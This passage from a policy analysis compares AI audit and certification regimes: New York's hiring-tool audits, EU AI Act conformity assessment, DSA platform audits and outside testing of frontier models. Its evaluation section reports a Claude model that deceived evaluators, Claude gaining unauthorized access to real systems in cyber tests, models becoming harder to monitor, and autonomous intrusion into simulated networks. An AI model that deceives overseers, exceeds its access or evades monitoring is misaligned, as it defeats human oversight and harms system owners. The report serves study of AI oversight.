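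They cannot prove that employers are withholding bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so, because a posted ratio of 0.67 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's penalty. If half of 100 audits contained a ratio below 0.8, and employers posted all the good reports but only two of the bad ones, 96% of the posted reports would show no ratio below 0.8. Unlike in Gujarat, where auditors falsified their readings, this problem can arise in New York even when the audit is accurate, because the client decides whether anyone sees it.

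### What auditors could get from employers and vendors

Most employers lease their hiring tools from vendors, but the law makes the employer alone responsible for obtaining an audit. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Wright and colleagues found that, as a result, employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's underlying system or training data. An auditor can still calculate the ratio, which requires only records of who applied and whom the tool selected, but explaining a low ratio is much harder without that access.

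The data used in these audits may be poor. Many employers don't know the race or sex of all their applicants, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. The city's only requirement for test data is that the audit summary explain where it came from. An employer may also limit the data to one region or period if it discloses this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* finds that the rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

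Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) work for Eticas, an audit company that built software to carry out the required calculations. The difficulties they list in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* include the law's data requirements, the reliability of the data, the choice of groups and the impact ratio itself. Automation helps with the arithmetic, which was not the hard part. If an employer's file omits some of the people the tool rejected, even an honest and competent auditor will calculate a misleading ratio. PIP's certifier had the same weakness, because it relied on documents from the company it was checking.

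### How the city enforced the law

The department relied mainly on complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to Hoodline (2026). The low number is unsurprising because rejected applicants usually cannot tell that software was involved, and even a posted notice doesn't show whether an audit was done properly.

People who did try to complain might not have got through. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, had staff place test calls to the city's 311 helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

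In a report published in December 2025, the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

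The department overlooked problems even among employers that had made a visible effort to comply. All 32 companies it checked came from lists of employers that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as having posted audits, so the review left out employers that had posted nothing.

The department responded that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that rarely looks for violations will have little evidence of them. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office, monitor the annual deadline and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations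 without complaints, or to investigate all of the Comptroller's 17 cases.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement. The department defended itself by citing a lack of resources, which fits the Comptroller's reading better.

### Changes since the Comptroller's report

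The city has since given the department a larger budget and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. In an autumn speech on AI, he emphasized enforcing existing laws, The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. More staff would address the department's complaint about resources, but would not change the definition that lets employers exclude themselves.

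The city's audit rules have changed little. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the City Council ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Hoodline reports that a separate bill would create a city AI office to take complaints through an online portal and recommend enforcement actions. Fisher Phillips describes state proposals that would close the loophole for tools that play a lesser role in decisions and would let applicants sue vendors and developers as well as employers.

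New York State has also amended its Human Rights Law on disparate impact. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that a business necessity does not justify a practice if a less discriminatory one would serve it as well. This increases the legal risk of a low impact ratio, which should encourage some employers to fix their tools but gives others a stronger reason not to publish their audits. Illinois regulates more directly, and since January 2026 has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

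### A first market and a public record

Defenders of the law can fairly argue that it created an auditing practice where almost none had existed. Within a month of the start of enforcement, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports. By November 2024, at least 116 were public. The law also gave auditors paying clients and a chance to try out methods, and firms now compete for the work. One of them, DCI Consulting, publishes *NYC Local Law 144*, which gives advice on choosing an auditor.

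Five of those first 19 reports came from software vendors, which the law does not cover. The vendors presumably expected an audit to help them sell their products. This modestly supports the idea that one audit can serve both a regulator and a buyer, although a vendor with a poor result had no reason to volunteer it.

The audit market has grown with little pressure for quality. The city does not license auditors or set a failing score, and it rarely checked their work. An employer that only wants to meet the legal minimum has little reason to pay for a deeper investigation, especially one that might produce evidence against it. A careful audit firm could still win clients who want to understand their tools.

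The published audits have been more useful to investigators than to job seekers. Wright and colleagues found that none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply, and the city keeps no central collection of them. But the Comptroller could test the department's reviews, which had found one problem among 32 companies, only because employers had put their audits online.

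The same arrangement exposes employers to scrutiny only if they publish their audits. The city could require auditors to send it every completed report, so that clients could no longer withhold an unfavorable one. It would also need a register of the hiring tools employers use, including tools they consider exempt, because auditors would have no report to send for an employer that never ordered an audit.

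## Certification under European law: the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The European Union also regulates hiring software, but it puts the main duty on the company that makes the tool rather than the employer that uses it. Under the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system (usually its maker) must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. A provider that completes this procedure, which EU product law calls conformity assessment, may attach the CE marking and sell the system in all 27 member states.

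For seven of the eight groups of sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, the provider assesses its own system. The Act therefore does not require a third-party check of every high-risk system, though people often describe it as doing so.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, such as biometrics, education, recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Annex I lists existing EU safety laws for products such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system that is a safety component of such a product, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if the product law requires a third-party assessment.

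The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page in its online guide to the Act, sets out who assesses the systems in Annex III. The rules for products and all the dates below come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the digital omnibus on AI.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
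| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonized standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |

A harmonized standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. Providers may prove compliance some other way, but they then carry more of the burden of proof.

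For biometrics, the standard also affects who checks the system. This makes some sense because outside judgment is most useful where nobody has agreed on the criteria. But a standard only specifies what to check and doesn't ensure that auditors report honestly. In Gujarat, auditors falsified readings even though the legal limit was precise.

Providers of biometric systems that need an outside check may choose any notified body, unless the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for an EU institution. In those cases, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

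The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III without a new act of Parliament. It has to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The exemption for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring therefore partly reflects a shortage of assessors, not only a judgment that these uses are less dangerous.

### A recruitment tool

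Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The National Law Review lists employment among the stand-alone high-risk uses, so the company follows the internal procedure in *Annex VI* of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. It checks that its quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring, complies with the Act. It then checks its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements, and confirms that it designed the tool, and will monitor it after sale, as the documentation describes. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database.

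Nobody outside the provider has to examine the tool. The provider itself must check far more than New York's impact ratio, including possible bias in the training data, but the CE marking is still its own claim, backed by the threat of a fine. In New York an outsider confirms that one narrow number. A cautious employer might reasonably want both the provider's broader assessment and an outside check.

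European providers may have better data than New York's auditors, who often don't know applicants' race. The omnibus allows providers, as well as companies that use high-risk systems, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity or health if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

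The Act also deals better with companies that exempt themselves. A provider may conclude that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk, but it must write down its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Tools that rank applicants rarely qualify for this exemption, because the Act always treats an Annex III system that profiles individuals as high-risk.

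The exemption for tools already on sale is a larger gap. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers therefore have a reason to release a tool in November 2027 rather than January 2028. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Software providers change their products often, which should limit the exemption, but they will have a reason to call each change minor.

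An AI system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count, even if the system keeps learning from its users. This exemption is sensible for small adjustments, but it also means that the system a customer uses can differ from the one the provider assessed.

### An AI component in a medical device

Suppose a company makes software that flags suspected strokes in brain scans. EU medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess such software. That body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment, so the company does not go through a separate procedure. Under the omnibus, the notified body must also assess the company's quality management system and keep it under surveillance afterwards.

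The notified body can inspect much more than TÜV Rheinland did at PIP. Annex VII of the Act entitles it to the training and test data where necessary, and it can demand further tests or run its own. It can also get white-box access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means have failed. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

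The stroke software needs an outside assessor because medical device law requires one. Some other product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonized standards, and the omnibus confirms that adding a high-risk AI component does not remove this option. The manufacturer must then also follow harmonized standards that cover all the AI requirements, or specifications the Commission issues in their place. Machinery is no longer part of this system. The Commission will instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

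Device certifiers also need time to qualify for AI work. The omnibus lets notified bodies under existing product laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026 if authorities have already checked that they meet conditions including independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The AI rules for medical devices start six months after that, so a certifier that applies late could lose its authority just as its clients begin to need it. To save time, a certifier can make a single application for designation under device law and the AI Act where the device rules provide for one.

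In one case, the provider apparently loses its choice of assessor. The AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces much of the Act, is now responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large platforms. The Commission must entrust these assessments to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the job if it performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly but can no longer reward leniency with repeat business.

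This is the part of the AI Act closest to Gujarat's reformed audits, but it will cover very few systems, mainly biometric ones. AI components of regulated products mostly fall outside it, and the providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves.

### Late standards and later deadlines

The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year. The lawmakers' main reason was that the standards and the national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

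According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, with updates to October 2026), the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver harmonized standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonized standard was available, and the rest were still in development.

That standard, EN 18286, concerns quality management. CEN-CENELEC (2026) announced it in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The standard gives providers a recognized way to meet Article 17 of the Act, which covers how a company governs, documents and controls its work. It does not set out how accurate or robust a particular system must be.

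A company could follow EN 18286 faithfully and still build a recruitment tool that works badly. The breast implant maker PIP also had a certified quality system, and it sold substandard implants. Following the standard also doesn't yet let a biometrics provider avoid a notified body, because that option depends on standards for the system itself. If those standards are still missing in December 2027, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessor. That could produce a queue, since the omnibus also describes the national frameworks for conformity assessment as late.

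The organizations that draft the standards largely decide what passing an assessment means, and outsiders have struggled to follow their work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The European Commission's reply to the inquiry describes the group's concern as the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the drafting organizations are more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness could slow the committees further, but it might still be worthwhile because a presumption of conformity gives their choices a legal force that private standards normally lack.

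### What the Code of Practice asks of outside evaluators

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules that require no conformity assessment or certificate. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not require an outside evaluator.

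Independent experts drafted the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to testing them internally. The chapter singles out the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

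Evaluators must know the relevant field, have experience testing models and protect sensitive information. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. It must not store or analyze their test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the same test again.

A company can skip outside evaluation in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks of dangerous ability, and the company must know of no other difference that would raise the risk.
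- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models saves effort on minor updates, but the company itself decides whether the models are similar, and an outside evaluator might be the most likely to notice a mistake. The exception for a failed search is harder to do without while there are few evaluators, but a company could also fail to find one because it offered a low fee or unattractive terms. In both cases the AI Office has to judge the company's explanation, so it needs enough expertise to challenge it.

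The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but can propose its own way of doing so.

Signing also brings less legal protection than following a harmonized standard. According to the European Parliament's note, the Commission presents the Code as a comparable tool for compliance, yet only standards carry the presumption of conformity. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. A signatory can cite the Code as evidence that it complies, but the AI Office can still find that it does not.

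The Code also relies on internal checks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment that requires companies to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to provide the people and computing power for each. An internal assurance team can see things that an external evaluator would miss, but it cannot replace one because it works for the company.

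### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines for another year. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the European Commission has requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

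The companies themselves will answer the Commission's questions. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, the Future Society and two other civil-society groups argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including figures for computing power and evaluation results. They also urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, itself campaigns for strict AI rules, but the letter's point about self-declarations is sound, because even the Code's outside evaluators examine what the developer shows them.

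The Commission can itself evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. The omnibus sets out further powers for AI systems under the Commission's supervision. AI Office staff can enter business premises, copy records, question employees and order a company to give access to its system. The Office can also appoint outside auditors and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs it.

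These auditors would work for the regulator rather than the company, but the Office's budget will limit how often it uses them. The omnibus calls for adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process.

### The audits of large platforms

The EU has more experience with compulsory outside audits under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, from handling users' complaints to reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content.

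Under the omnibus, the assessment of an AI system that is part of a very large platform, or is one itself, starts with the platform's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

The rules on independence are stricter than New York's. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services connected with the audit in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards. Its fee cannot depend on the result. However, the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and may keep the same one for up to ten years in a row. In Gujarat, a three-year limit did not stop auditors from reporting falsely.

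Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did much of the work. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a smaller company that specializes in auditing AI systems. The large firms have long examined clients' controls and records, but working out whether a recommendation algorithm harms teenagers takes a different skill.

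An auditor gives each obligation a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor checks 50 obligations and a platform has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of avoiding a negative opinion is 0.95^50, or about 8%. A careful platform with one minor fault gets the same overall opinion as a reckless one with twenty faults, so readers have to read the individual conclusions to tell the difference.

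Audit conclusions are firmer for some duties than for others. An auditor can easily verify that a platform has a free complaint system, but the Digital Services Act also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks and gives no figure for how much reduction is enough. The auditor has to choose a criterion, and the platform's own documents are the obvious place to start.

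The Digital Services Act sets clearer consequences for a bad result than New York's law does. A platform whose audit opinion is not fully positive has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. It must later publish both the audit report and its response, although it can remove confidential material. A platform therefore cannot hide an unfavorable audit, whereas some New York employers appear to have done so.

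The Commission has acted without waiting for auditors to find violations. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits came out, and two years later fined the company €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Audits can add evidence to such cases, but the Commission needs its own investigators to check whether that evidence is correct.

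### One market, and the cost of entering it

The commercial argument for EU certification is that a company completes one procedure and can then sell in 27 countries. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. If each country ran a separate procedure at the same price, a company selling throughout the EU would pay between about €644,000 and €1.1 million. Countries would probably recognize some of each other's work, so the real saving is smaller. It could still be large for a company that sells in many countries, but one that sells only in Portugal gains much less.

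The Commission's earlier figures were lower. When it proposed the Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification to add €3,000 to €7,500, or between 5% and 9% of the system's value in total. The two estimates may not cover the same costs, so the difference does not prove that costs have risen.

Neither estimate covers the cost to a start-up of building a quality management system from nothing, which a 2021 study for the Commission put at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. A medical device maker already has most of such a system, but a small recruitment software company may not. The omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and allows small companies a simpler quality system. This saves money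 but may give assessors less documentation to review.

Delay causes different problems. A company that designs its product before the standards exist has to guess what they will require and may have to redo the work, which is one reason given in the omnibus for the postponement. Because of the postponement, companies that prepared for August 2026 lost some of the advantage they had paid for, and job applicants must wait until December 2027 for the Act's protection.

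Most of the commercial benefit comes from having the same rules in every country, and outside verification contributes less than the CE marking might suggest. The recruitment company in the example can enter the whole market by declaring its own compliance. This is cheap and quick, but an employer in Madrid or Warsaw gets no independent evidence that the tool works. The maker of the stroke software has to wait for a notified body's assessment and pay its fee, but the hospital gets an independent opinion.

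## Outside testing of frontier models by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes

Europe's Code of Practice assumes that qualified outside evaluators exist. Four organizations have done much of the best-known outside testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that studies how much AI systems can do on their own, especially in AI research. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, looks for models that deceive their developers or users. The other two are the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). All four test models for dangerous abilities or behavior, but none issues certificates. They usually report their findings to the developer, which remains free to release the model anyway.

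### How an evaluation runs

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 is a good example because METR publishes the terms. The two sides first agree on a scope, which can be narrow. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not set out to verify that Anthropic had stayed within the thresholds in its own policies. It also did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The evaluation therefore does not show that the model is safe in general.

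METR (2026) had ten business days to send Claude Mythos 5.1 prompts and tasks through an API, the interface that outside programs use, and could read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities, and made an employee available for an interview. METR relied primarily on this information and on what it knew of earlier models, and supplemented them with its own tests, such as a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. This was a sensible use of the time, but an error in the company's figures could carry over into the independent assessment.

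METR then drafts a summary, which Anthropic can review and edit. METR signs off on the final text, which appears in the system card, the document about testing that a developer publishes with a new model. Such a review lets a developer correct mistakes and protect secrets. METR's sign-off guards against distortion, but readers cannot see what changed between the draft and the final version.

A published evaluation may also be out of date. METR (2026) made its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9. By then it had finished a fuller assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment. There, METR calls the version of Mythos 5.2 it tested "Model 3 Early", so the findings apply to the released model only to the extent that later training left the model unchanged.

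### Who pays the evaluators and what they can do

| Evaluator | Who pays | How it gets access | What it can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mainly donors | Agreement with the developer | Report it, within the terms of the agreement |
| Apollo Research | Grants and commercial work | Agreement with the developer | Advise the developer, and report it within the terms of the agreement |
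| AISI | The British government | Agreement with the developer | Tell the developer and the government, and publish |
| CAISI | The US government | Agreement with the developer, or downloading public weights | Tell the developer and the government, and publish |

METR was not paid for the Anthropic evaluations, so it had no fee of the kind that compromised auditors in Gujarat. It still depends on developers, because a company offended by an evaluation may not give METR access to its next model. Government institutes have the same problem to a lesser degree. AISI says it has priority access to leading models and substantial computing resources, and a company has more to lose by refusing a government than by refusing a nonprofit. But AISI is a research organization within a government department, not a regulator.

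CAISI's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, from 2024, were voluntary, though bills in Congress would require developers to provide access before release. Testers don't need the developer's cooperation if a model's weights can be downloaded, and CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025.

Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 shows how limited an evaluator's power is. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of the model, even inside the company, because it deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Apollo could not have enforced this advice. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. To its credit, it published Apollo's advice in its system card of May 2025.

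The clearest recent case of a bad test result stopping a release came from a developer's own tests. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI had already described an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The episode is evidence that internal testing can have serious consequences, but it is weaker evidence about the models that passed, because OpenAI both ran the tests and set the standard.

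### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside evaluator can also examine a developer's reasoning. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and sets out the evidence. METR has reviewed several of them.

In the earliest case, from October 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether Anthropic had hidden anything that mattered. METR agreed with the company's assessment. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had mostly presented the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, though more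 analysis would have helped in places.

The review that METR (2026) published in May was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR's broader objection was that the argument left out the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

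METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's report, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. It also relied on evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including its own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

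The review was reassuring about whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous but worrying about whether Anthropic's own assessments were reliable, which matters more for the next model. A certificate that recorded only pass or fail would have left out this second finding, the most useful part of the review. The review also came too late to prevent the release if Anthropic's conclusion had been wrong, and some of the reassuring evidence existed only because the model was already in use.

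METR published its original and updated reviews and described the differences, so readers can see how Anthropic's changes affected METR's judgment. Readers cannot see this in METR's short summaries for system cards. But Anthropic still largely decides when outsiders review its reasoning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not.

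Preparing records for outside review can reveal problems that a company's own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. The company might not have found this incident if it had not been preparing its records for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

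### AISI's hardest simulated network

AISI tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger defenses than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a vulnerability. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

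AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. Each model had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems without human help. The times and costs below come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
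| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved the range in all 12 of its runs. The five hours presumably refer to the fastest run, since the median was three times as long. Twelve runs are enough to show that the model usually solves this range, because if its true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time.

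They are not enough to show how it would do against a real company, and AISI is open about the reasons. Several conditions made the attack easier:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which the public versions have.
- The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.
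- A configuration error let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking through its outer layer.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or accumulated old software, and it is hard to say whether this made the attack easier or harder. Other conditions probably led AISI to underestimate the danger. Better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could have helped the models do better, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

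The test is therefore strong evidence that these models can find and carry out an attack that nobody planned for them. It is much weaker evidence about the risk from the public products, because AISI did not test their safeguards here. A business choosing an AI supplier would need a separate test of those safeguards. A government planning its defenses can use the result without one, because it needs early warning of what models can do if someone gets around the safeguards.

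According to AISI, the result supports OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber rating, "Critical". OpenAI applies this rating to a model that can, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The outside evidence is valuable even though it matches OpenAI's own assessment, because other companies and governments need not take OpenAI's word for how dangerous its models are.

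### Tests that wear out

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a second outside evaluator, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI found that the same model could take over a hardened network. Both findings may be correct, because the targets differed and AISI's network had a configuration error. But "hardened" has no agreed meaning in these tests, so a regulator cannot easily combine the two results.

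The tests also differ widely in how much progress they show. On Irregular's individual network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, which looks like a small improvement. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded. A test can't show how much better a new model is when the previous model already scored close to 100%.

Models have solved AISI's ranges quickly. About eight months passed between the first success on The Last Ones and the report that two models had solved Zero Energy, and the pace surprised AISI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

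METR has the same difficulty. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

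Running out of hard tests affects an evaluator's independence as well as its accuracy, because it has to rely more on what the developer tells it. For Mythos 5 in June, METR relied on its own tests and background knowledge, plus a small amount of information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, information from Anthropic was a primary source, though two evaluations do not establish a trend.

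### What a clean result supports

A test of dangerous ability asks whether a model can do something, so one success may be enough to settle the matter. A test of reliability asks how often a model does something it should not, and the evaluator hopes to see nothing at all. The nearly 3,000 clean prompts that Kaur calculated for a harm rate of one in a thousand follow from a general rule. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

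(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

An evaluator who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | Below about 1% | 10,000 |
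| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% | 1,000 |
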